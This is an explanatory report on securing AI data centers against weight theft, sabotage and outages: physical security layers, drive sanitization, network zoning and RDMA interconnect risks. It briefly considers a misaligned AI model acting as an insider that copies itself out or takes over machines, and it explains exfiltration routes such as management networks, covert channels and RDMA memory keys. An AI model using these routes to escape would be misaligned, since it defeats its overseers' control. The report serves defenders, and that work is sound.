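# Physical and Network Security of AI Training Clusters and Data Centers

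## What an AI data center holds and how it can be attacked

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses very large numbers of accelerators and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. Accelerators are the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic of modern AI. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their most capable models in these facilities and run them there for customers. A cluster is a group of accelerators that work together on one job over a shared network, and the largest clusters contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

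Securing an AI data center means controlling who and what gets in, physically or over the network, and what gets out. Much of this work is the same as at banks, telephone exchanges and ordinary data centers, but the main asset is unusual. It is the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

### One model's path through the building

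Training data, such as text, code and images, arrives over internet links or private lines, and engineers put it on storage servers close to the accelerators. The training program then divides the job across the cluster. Each accelerator processes its share of the data, calculates how the weights should change, and exchanges results with the others before the next step begins. This traffic is so heavy that the accelerators have their own fast network, the interconnect, separate from the one that connects the building to the outside. Much of the traffic uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its operating system. RDMA saves time, but security software running in the operating system may never detect the transfer.

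At this scale, some piece of hardware is nearly always failing. The training program therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state from which the run can resume. When training ends, engineers copy the finished weights to inference servers, the machines that run the model to answer requests. These servers may be in the same hall or on another continent.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A full checkpoint is usually several times larger because the training state includes running totals for every parameter. A single accelerator has at most a few hundred gigabytes of memory, so one working copy of the model is spread across roughly eight of them, and a popular service needs many copies. By the time customers use the model, its weights exist in a series of checkpoints and in the memory of machines at several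 sites. According to Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, they are sometimes also on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. Thiergart co-leads a cross-industry group that wants AI companies to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

Encryption protects these copies in storage and in transit. It helps less while they are in use, because the accelerator has to work on unencrypted numbers, and an attacker who controls the machine at that point may be able to read them. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by keeping data inside a hardware-isolated area that even the machine's administrator cannot open. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what mattered most in AI security. A government strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI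 assets, which no data center operator can supply, ranked first. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which engineers have yet to develop, ranked eighth.

The rest of the building keeps the servers running. Servers and switches sit in rows of tall frames called racks. Most server boards carry a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that can restart or reconfigure the server remotely even when its main system is off. Administrators reach the BMCs, the switches and the power equipment through a separate management network. Pumps, chillers, batteries and generators have their own control systems, called operational technology (OT). The US standards agency NIST has drafted guidance that sorts the networks of an AI data center into zones, because an intruder on any of them may be able to reach the others.

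### What attackers want

Copying the weights has drawn the most attention because, according to the US research institute RAND (2024), they combine everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids these costs. He needs only the model's architecture, which he might work out from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). He can also strip out the safety training, as Thiergart noted, and the developer loses any say over who uses the model and for what.

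An attacker may instead want to alter a model or the machines it runs on without anyone noticing. Thiergart considered this threat serious even if China has caught up with American developers and has little left to steal. She argued that if AI systems come to do most AI research, a lead of weeks could be decisive, and each side would gain from secretly sabotaging the other's training runs. The damage could be gradual, with a model underperforming slightly and using up resources while its developers look for an ordinary bug. This is a forecast based on incentives, not a report of actual attacks, but protections against copying would miss this kind of harm.

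Attackers' remaining aim is to stop the data center from operating by wrecking equipment, cutting power or locking the operators out. Checkpoints limit how much progress a training run loses in a crash, if a copy survives elsewhere.

Measures against one of these harms can worsen another or leave it unaddressed. Keeping copies of a model at many sites makes the service harder to knock out but gives a thief more places to try. An air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside, hampers theft but doesn't protect against a severed power line. RAND's report covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, not sabotage or outages, so its ratings don't measure a facility's overall security.

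### The routes in

RAND listed 38 ways to access model weights, in nine categories. It included a method if its researchers found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. Against a data center, these methods and those used for sabotage follow six routes.

The obvious way in is through the outside network. Attackers use stolen passwords, badly configured systems and software flaws, including zero-days (flaws the vendor does not yet know about). A commercial model has to be available online, so some path must lead from the internet to machines that hold its weights.

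The management network has fewer entry points, but an intruder who reaches it gains more power, because administrators use it to control machines from below the operating system.

Physical intrusions range from a visitor leaving a small device behind to an armed break-in or a military takeover, which are at the extreme end of RAND's list. The cheap methods deserve more attention than they get. RAND cites a USB cable, sold for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into.

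Attackers can tamper with equipment before it reaches the data center. Servers are the usual concern, but cables, cooling units and power systems also come from long chains of suppliers.

Insiders have legitimate access. A hostile intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. Insiders include the AI company's employees, its contractors and, where the developer does not own the building, the staff of the landlord or cloud provider. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Thiergart would also count AI models as insiders, since a misaligned model running in the data center might try to copy itself out or take over machines.

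An attacker who only wants to stop the data center's work can target its power and buildings. They can do this through the OT systems or by hitting the site from outside, as drones did in 2026.

Real operations combine several of these, and RAND warned that a strong defense against one category of attack gives no protection against the rest. Its experts knew some routes much better than others. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human spies and signals leaking from hardware. They also disagreed more about the abilities of strong attackers than of weak ones.

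RAND used this list to build a scale of five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. Level 1 should hold off amateurs, level 3 should hold off cybercrime syndicates and many insiders, and Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The field now commonly measures security by these levels, although they are based on interviews with 32 experts rather than tests of working facilities.

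### What the defenders have neglected

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, written by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, focuses on the data center. It draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich looked for problems that are specific to AI hardware, take a state's resources to exploit, and involve several vendors, none of which is responsible for the fix. They identified three neglected techniques.

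Side-channel attacks recover secrets such as encryption keys from the power a chip draws or the electromagnetic signals it gives off. IAPS judged that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these attacks, but independent researchers have difficulty checking because the chip designs are secret. Side-channel attacks were also among the topics RAND's experts disagreed on most, so the size of the danger is uncertain, though the lack of outside testing is a good reason to worry.

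In a hardware supply chain attack, the attacker plants a backdoor in equipment before it is installed. IAPS considered components made in China especially risky but did not treat components made elsewhere as safe.

Weight exfiltration is the last stage of a theft, when an attacker who is already inside moves the weight files out. IAPS distinguished three routes: the main networks ("in-band"), the management networks ("out-of-band") and covert channels, which are paths not built to carry data. An operator who monitors only the main internet connection will miss exfiltration through the other two.

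IAPS argued for acting soon mainly because companies are still building these facilities, and security is simpler and cheaper to build in than to add afterwards. Some features cannot be added later. US operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024, and they plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. IAPS also doubted that companies would do enough unprompted, because a breach would harm national security and competitors as well as the firm that pays for the security.

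### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

The size of the weights helps the defender. Nobody can memorize 2 terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and an operator can look for a transfer of that size leaving the building. Anthropic therefore caps the rate at which data may leave the systems that hold its weights. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weights, so a company can also protect them with an interface that lets staff run or test the model without being able to copy it.

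Algorithmic ideas lack these advantages. Thiergart pointed out that a valuable secret may be a couple of lines of code. Researchers need to know such secrets to do their jobs, and they still know them when they go home. The Google engineer she cited left with more than 500 documents on chip design, too little data for a cap on outbound traffic to catch.

A model file's large size makes it hard to steal through slow or covert channels, but does little to stop a person at the rack, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. An attacker can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, though this lowers the model's quality somewhat. The size gives defenders more time and makes a theft easier to detect, but neither helps much if nobody is monitoring or if physical access is uncontrolled.

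A developer can also imitate a stronger model without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer trains its own model on the stronger model's answers. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, relayed Anthropic's statement that three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. RAND counts distillation among its 38 methods, but fences and network zones do little to prevent it, because the data leave as ordinary answers to apparent customers.

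### The public record of theft

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This review of the evidence, which has an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, also notes other breaches at AI companies and warns that AI data centers may not withstand the most capable attackers.

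The finding does not cover leaks. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and Mistral traced its leak to an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required an attacker to break into a data center.

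Incidents since then have not changed the answer. In April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor, according to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. That was a serious lapse, but having access to a model is different from having its weights. In September researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they were working within a bug-hunting program. They reached the company's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), and code holds the small, portable secrets.

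The clean record offers little reassurance. Skilled intruders often stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. Victims may also keep breaches secret. OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it had concluded that the hacker was acting alone, and IAPS noted that most AI companies have no duty to report such incidents.

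The limited ratings available support this. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarized that report, which relied on two people familiar with the matter and which Reuters could not verify. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the method, but Anthropic's own position is similar. In its August risk report, the company said that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days, and that no frontier developer meets that standard.

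## Google's six layers of building security

Network defenses can't stop a stranger from walking up to a rack and pulling out a drive, so protection starts with the building. Google is a useful example of good ordinary practice because it has described its methods publicly for about a decade. These descriptions are partly advertising, and outsiders can do little to check them.

Google's *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security* lists six layers, from the property line to the room where staff destroy old disks.

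### From the property line to the control room

The first layer is a fence with signs. It barely slows a determined intruder, but it keeps people from wandering in by mistake, so anyone found inside would have trouble claiming they were lost.

Layer two, the secure perimeter, has a fence that is hard to climb, a barrier that stops vehicles, thermal cameras, and guards who patrol around the clock. The cameras detect body heat in the dark, and their views overlap, so one broken camera won't necessarily leave a gap. This layer should detect someone approaching on foot and keep a truck from ramming the building. It doesn't protect against drones or people whose badges open the gate.

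Layer three controls entry to the building. Wong (2020), a Google employee, toured a site and described the checks in *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*. Every access point has a badge reader, and each badge lets its owner only as far in as their job requires, a rule known as least privilege. Some doors also have a circle lock, a tubular mantrap that holds one person at a time while it checks their badge and scans their eyes. The eye scan stops someone from using a stolen badge, and the tube prevents tailgating, in which someone slips in behind an authorized person. Elsewhere, each door or gate must close before the next person or vehicle can badge in, and a door that stays open too long sets off an alarm.

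Deliveries come through a loading dock with no open route to the rest of the data center. Trucks need approval to enter, and a guard must be present whenever a shipment arrives or leaves.

Visitors and outside repair crews have legitimate reasons to be inside, but the operator knows less about them than about its own staff. Operators usually assign an escort to stay with them throughout the visit. This deters theft and wandering, but an escort who doesn't understand the repair can't tell whether the technician is also doing something else.

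Layer four is the security operations center, where staff watch the cameras and alarms for the whole site at all hours. The center is not a barrier, but without its staff the sensors in the other layers would only produce recordings.

### Why the alarm has to come early

A well-equipped intruder can eventually get through any fence or door. Barriers delay the intruder so that guards have time to arrive, but the delay helps only after someone has detected the intrusion. According to Sandia National Laboratories, which does security research for the US government, detection and response together must take less time than the adversary needs to finish the task.

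Suppose an intruder needs 12 minutes to reach and wreck a server: one to climb the fence, one to cross the yard, three to break into the building, three to get through the inner doors and four at the rack. The guards need six minutes, one to check the alarm on camera and five to get there. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm after the first minute, the intruder still has 11 minutes of work left, and the guards arrive with five to spare. With the same barriers but no alarm until the intruder gets through the inner doors, only four minutes of work are left, and the guards arrive two minutes late. A taller fence without a sensor wouldn't help, because the extra delay would come before the alarm.

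Guards have a little longer to stop a thief, who also has to get out, than a saboteur, who may have finished at the rack. Google's descriptions don't give figures for how long its barriers hold or how quickly its guards respond, so a reader can't compare the two times for a real site.

CPNI's *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings*, British government guidance for data centers, recommends deterring, detecting and delaying attackers to protect against break-ins and terrorism. For covert attackers, its successor body, NPSA, instead recommends putting barriers, access controls and sensors as close to the asset as possible and prioritizing detection over delay. Even if a spy manages to copy a model, detection at least warns the owner. NPSA adds that protection close to the asset also helps against insiders, who pass through the outer layers every working day.

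### The server floor

Layer five is the data center floor, where staff must pass several identity checks. ServeTheHome, a technology site that reviewed Google's own video tour, reported that only technicians and engineers who need a particular floor can enter it. SiliconANGLE (2016) put the share of Google staff with access to the data centers at under one percent, and Wong used the same figure four years later. Access is less exclusive than that figure suggests, because one percent of the roughly 127,000 people Google's parent company employed in mid-2020 would be well over a thousand, and the figure leaves out contractors.

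Google also uses metal detection, cameras, laser-based intrusion detection and other controls to keep hardware from leaving the floor without authorization, according to Google Cloud. These controls are important because a stolen model can fit on a pocket-sized drive. *Google's data center security and design best practices* (DataCenterNews Asia Pacific, 2016) notes that the company also keeps access logs, activity records and camera footage. Logs rarely stop a theft in progress, but they help investigators work out who was near a machine and give staff who know about them a reason to follow the rules.

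Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* covers defenses against someone within arm's reach of a running machine, including an attacker who is already on the floor with a valid badge. Google removes or disables exposed ports, encrypts stored data and, in some cases, encloses racks behind locked doors with alarms. Software on each machine reports events such as a login attempt or a newly inserted device. If a rack door alarm goes off and a server case is opened at the same time, the system can shut down sensitive services, wipe their data, cut the rack off from the network and move the work to other machines.

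Google claims that an attacker who reaches a machine therefore can't extract any data. That depends on the sensors detecting the attacker and the wipe finishing before they can take any data. False alarms would also disrupt AI training more than ordinary cloud work, because a training job spread across a whole cluster may have to stop and restart from its last checkpoint, while a search service can keep running after losing a rack.

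These are commercial defenses. Government-grade secure rooms go further, for instance by shielding equipment so that outsiders can't pick up its electromagnetic signals.

### Which parts remember

Layer six is the crusher room, where staff destroy storage devices. They do this because hardware regularly leaves a data center as parts fail, warranties run out and newer machines arrive. A drive that leaves intact may end up in a stranger's hands within a week.

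The risk depends on whether a part keeps its contents without power. Most machines contain both kinds of memory.

| Part | Without power | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drive or solid-state drive | Keeps data | Checkpoints, finished weights, training data, logs |
| Server's main memory | Loses data | Normally nothing, soon after power-off |
| Accelerator's working memory | Loses data | Normally nothing, although it held part of the model while running |
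| Small flash chips on accelerator and server boards, including the BMC's | Keep data | Firmware, settings, error records, sometimes passwords or keys |
| Network switch | Flash keeps data, working memory loses it | Network layout, passwords, encryption keys |

A failed accelerator returned to the manufacturer is therefore unlikely to contain any weights, but the flash memory on its board still needs attention. Retired switches also need attention because an attacker could use them to map the network and get into it. A retired server may contain a forgotten drive, such as one that held temporary copies of checkpoints.

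The US government's guidance on media sanitization is NIST Special Publication 800-88. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), in its July draft, recommends that buyers ask vendors which components retain data, ideally before choosing the equipment. Under the draft, a part being repaired remains under the owner's control if the contract protects the confidentiality of the data, or if the repair happens on site under the owner's supervision. A part that is exchanged under warranty and won't come back is outside the owner's control, so the owner should sanitize it before returning it. Sanitizing a dead drive can be impossible, so some operators pay for contracts that let them keep failed drives and still get replacements.

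### Clearing, purging and destroying

NIST published the final version of the second revision in September 2025. It describes three methods of sanitization, which differ in how hard it would be for an attacker to recover data.

Clearing a drive means overwriting everything the user can reach through its normal interface, which defeats simple recovery tools. But solid-state drives have spare capacity that the user can't address. Chandramouli and Hibbard gave the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical space, of which 900 are accessible. Overwriting might miss all of the other 124 gigabytes, enough to hold 62 billion parameters at two bytes each, or about 6% of a trillion-parameter model.

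Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory but can leave the drive usable. It normally relies on commands built into the drive, so the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly.

Destroying a storage device, for example by melting, incinerating or shredding it, makes the device and its data unrecoverable. As drives store data more densely, even a small fragment can hold a lot of it. Chandramouli and Hibbard advised against shredding or pulverizing for all but the least sensitive data. According to Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a guide from the erasure-software company Blancco, the final text keeps that warning. It also recommends purging over clearing where possible, and destruction for highly sensitive media that leave the organization.

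Cryptographic erasure is a form of purging. If a drive holds only encrypted data, deleting the key makes the contents unreadable in a fraction of a second, however large the drive. This works only if encryption was on before any sensitive data reached the drive and every copy of the key is deleted, including backups. Connolly cautioned in the final text that future computers, including quantum computers, might break today's encryption. This matters for data that stays sensitive for decades, though model weights probably lose their value sooner.

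Google is now moving to this method. Its documentation from May 2024 describes overwriting each retired drive with zeros, checking the result, and crushing or shredding any drive that staff couldn't erase. Pescitelli (2025), in *The future of media sanitization at Google*, announced that from November 2025 the company would begin to rely on deleting keys instead, because modern drives are too large and complex to overwrite. Google can then reuse drives it would once have destroyed. The change makes sense for ordinary customer data, but it relies on a key-management system that few people can inspect, whereas anyone can watch a drive being shredded. Google says it independently verifies that keys are deleted. Replacing a drive is cheap, so if it has held a frontier model, it is reasonable to delete the key and destroy the drive too.

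### One failed drive, step by step

The following procedure is for a 16-terabyte solid-state drive that fails while holding an encrypted checkpoint. It combines Google's tracking of drives with NIST's advice on records, and the details are illustrative.

1. Monitoring software reports the failure and opens a repair ticket. The ticket records the drive's serial number, its server and slot, and the fact that it held model weights, which marks it for destruction.
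2. The key-management system deletes the drive's encryption key and all backups of it. If the key is stored outside the drive, this works even though the drive is dead. The log records which key went, when, and who approved it.
3. A technician badges onto the floor and removes the drive while a colleague watches. They scan its barcode, and the serial number has to match the ticket. Both sign.
4. They lock the drive in a sealed container and take it to the crusher room. The record shows the seal number, the time and the name of each person who had custody.
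5. Staff there check the seal and try the drive's built-in erase command. It fails, as it often will on broken hardware, and they record the failure so that nobody later mistakes an attempt for a success.
6. An operator scans the drive once more and shreds it as a colleague watches. They inspect the size of the pieces and, because shredding alone is too weak for data this sensitive, send the fragments to be melted or incinerated under the same controls. The certificate gives the make, model, serial number, method, equipment, date and place, with the names and signatures of those who checked the work.
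7. Someone outside the team compares the list of removed drives with the certificates. A serial number on the first list but not the second starts a search that day.

The last step is the easiest to skip. Chandramouli and Hibbard pointed out that if tracking breaks down earlier, certificates prove only that particular drives were sanitized. The certificates don't show whether other drives went missing before sanitization.

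### How Morgan Stanley lost track of its disks

In 2016 the investment bank Morgan Stanley closed two data centers, in New York State and Ohio, and hired a moving company to remove the equipment and get rid of the data. The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, describes what happened next. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

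The movers had no expertise in destroying data, so a specialist firm was supposed to wipe the devices. That firm logged each device in a database the bank could access and issued certificates for what it destroyed. Early in the job, the movers stopped using the firm and, without telling the bank, began selling devices to another company, which believed they had already been wiped. The new company issued paperwork stating only that it had taken possession of the goods. The movers forwarded this paperwork to the bank as certificates of destruction and charged for wiping that nobody had done.

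The movers handled about 4,900 devices. Many held no data, but 53 were storage arrays containing about 1,000 hard drives. An array spreads each file across several drives, so a single drive exposes less data than the full set. The bank's own rules advised against moving drives from one array together without secure transport. The movers shipped the drives together, still in their cabinets. The only evidence that about 8,000 backup tapes had been destroyed was an email sent 18 months later.

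Morgan Stanley had several chances to notice the problem. The specialist's certificates stopped coming, and the replacement paperwork carried an unfamiliar company's letterhead, but nobody at the bank reviewed it. In 2017 the bank lowered its risk rating for the movers from "moderate" to "low." It found out that October, when a consultant in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some drives in an online auction and could read the bank's data. Most of the drives are still missing, though in 2021 the bank obtained 14 more, 13 of which held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information.

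In a related case, the bank retired about 500 branch-office devices in 2019, then checked its inventories and couldn't find 42, including some from earlier years. The devices could encrypt data, but the bank didn't switch the feature on until 2018. Because of a manufacturer's flaw, it then encrypted only new data, so deleting the keys would have left the older files readable.

The bank notified about 15 million customers. The OCC (2020), which regulates national banks, fined it $60 million, and the SEC added $35 million. A group of states settled for another $6.5 million, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Security Lapses Affected Personal Information Belonging to More than 755,000 NJ Residents* (2023). The total was $101.5 million, far more than the cost of having an employee supervise the shredding.

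On another job, the movers certified the destruction of 61 servers containing 244 drives, but the serial numbers didn't match the bank's records. Each drive had more than one number, and the movers and the bank had recorded different ones. Because the drives had already been destroyed, the bank had to ask the manufacturers to reconcile the numbers.

### Honest staff and clean equipment

All six layers separate authorized people from unauthorized ones, so they are much weaker against an authorized technician who has taken a bribe. Least privilege limits that technician's access, and locked racks and exit screening make theft harder, but some workers must still be able to open the racks and run the shredder. When an AI developer rents space or computing power, some of those workers are employed by its partners.

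Google's layers also rely on equipment being secure when it arrives. The guard at the loading dock can check that a truck has approval and watch the unloading, but can't see whether someone altered a circuit board or its firmware before delivery. Wong noted that Google designs most of its own server boards, along with a security chip called Titan that identifies legitimate Google hardware. This makes tampering harder for outsiders, but Google still has to trust the factories that make the boards and chips. Most AI developers buy servers that other companies designed.

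## NIST's draft on networks inside AI data centers

An intruder who can't get through a mantrap may still reach the same servers over the network, and how far he gets depends on how the operator has connected them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) proposes a way to divide the networks inside AI data centers and lists the main threats to them. NIST released it as an initial public draft, Special Publication 800-239, on July 27. Comments closed on September 25, and no later version has appeared.

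NIST wrote the draft because the US government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Companies don't have to follow the draft, but the law firm Wiley Rein warned in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the government may write it into federal contracts, as it has done with other NIST publications.

The draft builds on earlier work on supercomputers, which also spread one job over many machines on a fast network. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer's systems into four zones, and the draft keeps them. An AI data center is harder to close off, though, because a commercial model takes requests from the public, while supercomputers mostly serve known researchers.

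### Four zones and the crossings between them

Guo and Tomlinson described what each zone does, without listing which connections to permit. The necessary ones follow mostly from the work.

| Zone | What it contains | What has to cross its border |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login services, the AI gateway that receives customers' requests, data transfer servers | Logins, requests and new data coming in; answers and approved data going out |
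| Management | Job scheduler, identity records, configuration tools, monitoring | Jobs and settings going to every other zone; logs coming back |
| Computing | Accelerator servers and their interconnect | Jobs and requests coming in; data and weights from storage; checkpoints and answers going out |
| Data storage | Training data, checkpoints, finished weights | Reads and writes by the computing zone; outside data arriving through the access zone |

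Segmentation means dividing a network so that traffic can cross between parts only at controlled points. An intruder who takes over the AI gateway on an undivided network can immediately attack the storage servers, the scheduler and every BMC. On a segmented network, the gateway can only pass requests to the inference servers, so the intruder has to break into one of those next, over a connection that the operator can monitor.

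That is still uncomfortably close, because inference servers hold the weights. A commercial service can't remove this path, but the operator can separate inference from training within the computing zone, so that an intruder who reaches the deployed model doesn't also reach the one in training. Guo and Tomlinson noted that some gateways will sit in the computing zone, for instance to serve AI agents. The operator then needs another controlled point inside the zone.

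The management zone benefits least from segmentation. Its tools have to reach everything, so an intruder who controls them faces few further barriers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the class of systems that give control over all the others. Operators would isolate it, harden the routes to the BMCs and vet firmware suppliers.

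### One training job under zero trust

Firewalls between zones do little against someone using a stolen password or a bribed employee's account. Guo and Tomlinson therefore recommended zero trust, in which the operator assumes intruders will get in and stops treating any request as safe just because of where it comes from. Every user, device and program has to keep proving its identity and permission.

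Here is how that could work when an engineer starts a training job. The details are illustrative.

1. The engineer logs in through the access zone with a password and a hardware key. The login service also checks that her laptop belongs to the company and has current software.
2. She submits the job to the scheduler in the management zone, which checks that her project may use this dataset and this many accelerators.
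3. The scheduler chooses the servers. Before a server gets any work, it must provide attestation, signed evidence of the hardware and software it is running.
4. The job receives its own credential, which expires within an hour unless the scheduler renews it. The credential lets the job read one dataset and nothing else.
5. To save a checkpoint, the job presents its credential again. The storage service lets it add a file to its own folder, but it can't change earlier files or open another project's folder.
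6. When the job ends, the scheduler stops renewing the credential. The engineer can't copy the checkpoint out of the data center unless a colleague approves a separate request.

Step 6 extends the draft's advice on human oversight. Guo and Tomlinson wanted a person to give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into production, and exporting its weights is at least as serious.

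With these checks in place, a stolen password is useless without the hardware key and the laptop, and a hijacked job can reach only one dataset and one folder. But a compromised training program has a valid credential and already holds the weights in its memory, so Guo and Tomlinson went too far when they wrote that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised. Their own list of threats includes a December 2022 attack that used a malicious package called torchtriton to target PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models. Code that arrives this way runs as part of an approved job and passes every check above.

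There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5, because the job's accelerators exchange data constantly while it runs and no service approves the individual exchanges.

### Traffic that ordinary tools can't inspect

At each training step, the accelerators exchange gradients, the numbers used to update the model's weights. One slow connection can hold up the whole job, so an inspection device that delays traffic even slightly leaves thousands of chips idle.

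The exchange runs over several kinds of link. NVLink, made by Nvidia, connects accelerators within a server or rack, where an operator has no place to install a firewall. Between racks, many clusters use InfiniBand, a dedicated high-speed network with its own switches. Others use RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), which carries the same kind of traffic on ordinary Ethernet equipment. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), engineers can inspect RoCE packets with standard tools. Continuous inspection is harder because each link may carry hundreds of gigabits per second. At 400 gigabits per second, a 2-terabyte model crosses a link in 40 seconds.

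Remote direct memory access (RDMA) causes the biggest problem for monitoring. A program first registers part of its memory with the server's network card, which issues a key for that region. The program sends the address and key to a partner machine, which can then read or write the region directly, without the processor that owns the memory running a matching operation for each transfer. With an extension called GPUDirect RDMA, the network card can directly access the accelerator's memory, where the weights are. Security software in the operating system can therefore observe the setup but may miss the transfers.

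Operators keep RDMA anyway because TCP, the standard internet protocol, is much slower. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in production systems at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. RDMA cut the average time to fetch model parameters by 35.7% and total processor use by 10.69%. In training, it shortened the slowest 1% of parameter updates by up to 74%. These systems recommend videos and advertisements, and they communicate differently from a cluster training a language model, so the percentages won't apply exactly to such a cluster.

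### Protecting the interconnect

Guo and Tomlinson's draft has fourteen sections on threats and challenges and six on solutions, none of which deals specifically with the interconnect, so operators have to look elsewhere for ways to protect it.

The simplest method is partitioning, in which the switches block traffic between machines that belong to different jobs or customers. This barely slows the network because the switches already decide where each packet goes. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes Bedrock, a stricter version in which programmable switches check the source of RDMA traffic and whether it has permission to reach its destination. For the most sensitive training runs, an operator can give the job a physically separate network, though that hardware may sit idle between runs. Neither partitioning nor a separate network stops a compromised server from reaching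 the others in its job, because those servers need to communicate.

Memory keys can limit what such a server reaches. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains that anyone with a valid key and the right address can use the memory without further authentication, so a leaked key permits fast copying that software checks don't catch. Operators can reduce this risk by registering as little memory as possible, letting keys expire quickly, and keeping each customer's memory and connections in a separate protection domain, a group that the network card won't mix with others. They can also move these controls onto a separate processor on the network card, where they are harder to change from a compromised server.

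RDMA has no built-in encryption, so someone who taps a cable between racks may be able to read the traffic. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that encrypts this traffic inside a programmable switch. The prototype reached 1.9 gigabits per second, while unencrypted RDMA reached 37.2 on the same laboratory equipment, but the comparison isn't exact because the encrypted test used very small packets. The prototype also used a simple form of encryption that leaves repeated patterns visible, and it didn't protect against tampering. Some expensive network cards can encrypt RDMA, which is a more realistic option for a large cluster, although it ties the operator to one vendor's hardware.

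Confidential computing, which keeps data in a hardware-isolated area, can also encrypt the links between accelerators. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost on one server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. They ran the same work with the protection on and off:

| Work on the eight-accelerator server | Added time per training step |
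|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter "mixture of experts" model, which uses only part of its network for each word | 11% |

Almost all of the delay came from encrypting traffic between accelerators, while the calculations ran at normal speed. A 13% slowdown adds about 12 days to a 90-day training run, which is expensive but bearable for a company that takes theft by states seriously. In a well-configured test on eight accelerators, inference lost only about 3% of its throughput.

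These figures don't cover a whole cluster. On the equipment Asad and Grunseid tested, turning on confidential computing blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data moving to another server has to pass through both servers' main memory. They didn't measure how much this slows the transfer. A newer standard, TDISP, should let the network card and the accelerator exchange protected data directly, once hardware and drivers support it. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, assumed the protection works and tested only its speed.

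### Checkpoints are copies of the model

Checkpoints stay in storage as complete files, often for months, whereas the interconnect carries weights and gradients only momentarily. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore recommended protecting checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

Guo and Tomlinson wrote that training needs frequent checkpoints but gave no interval. Supercomputer operators often estimate the best one with a simple formula:

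interval ≈ √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between failures)

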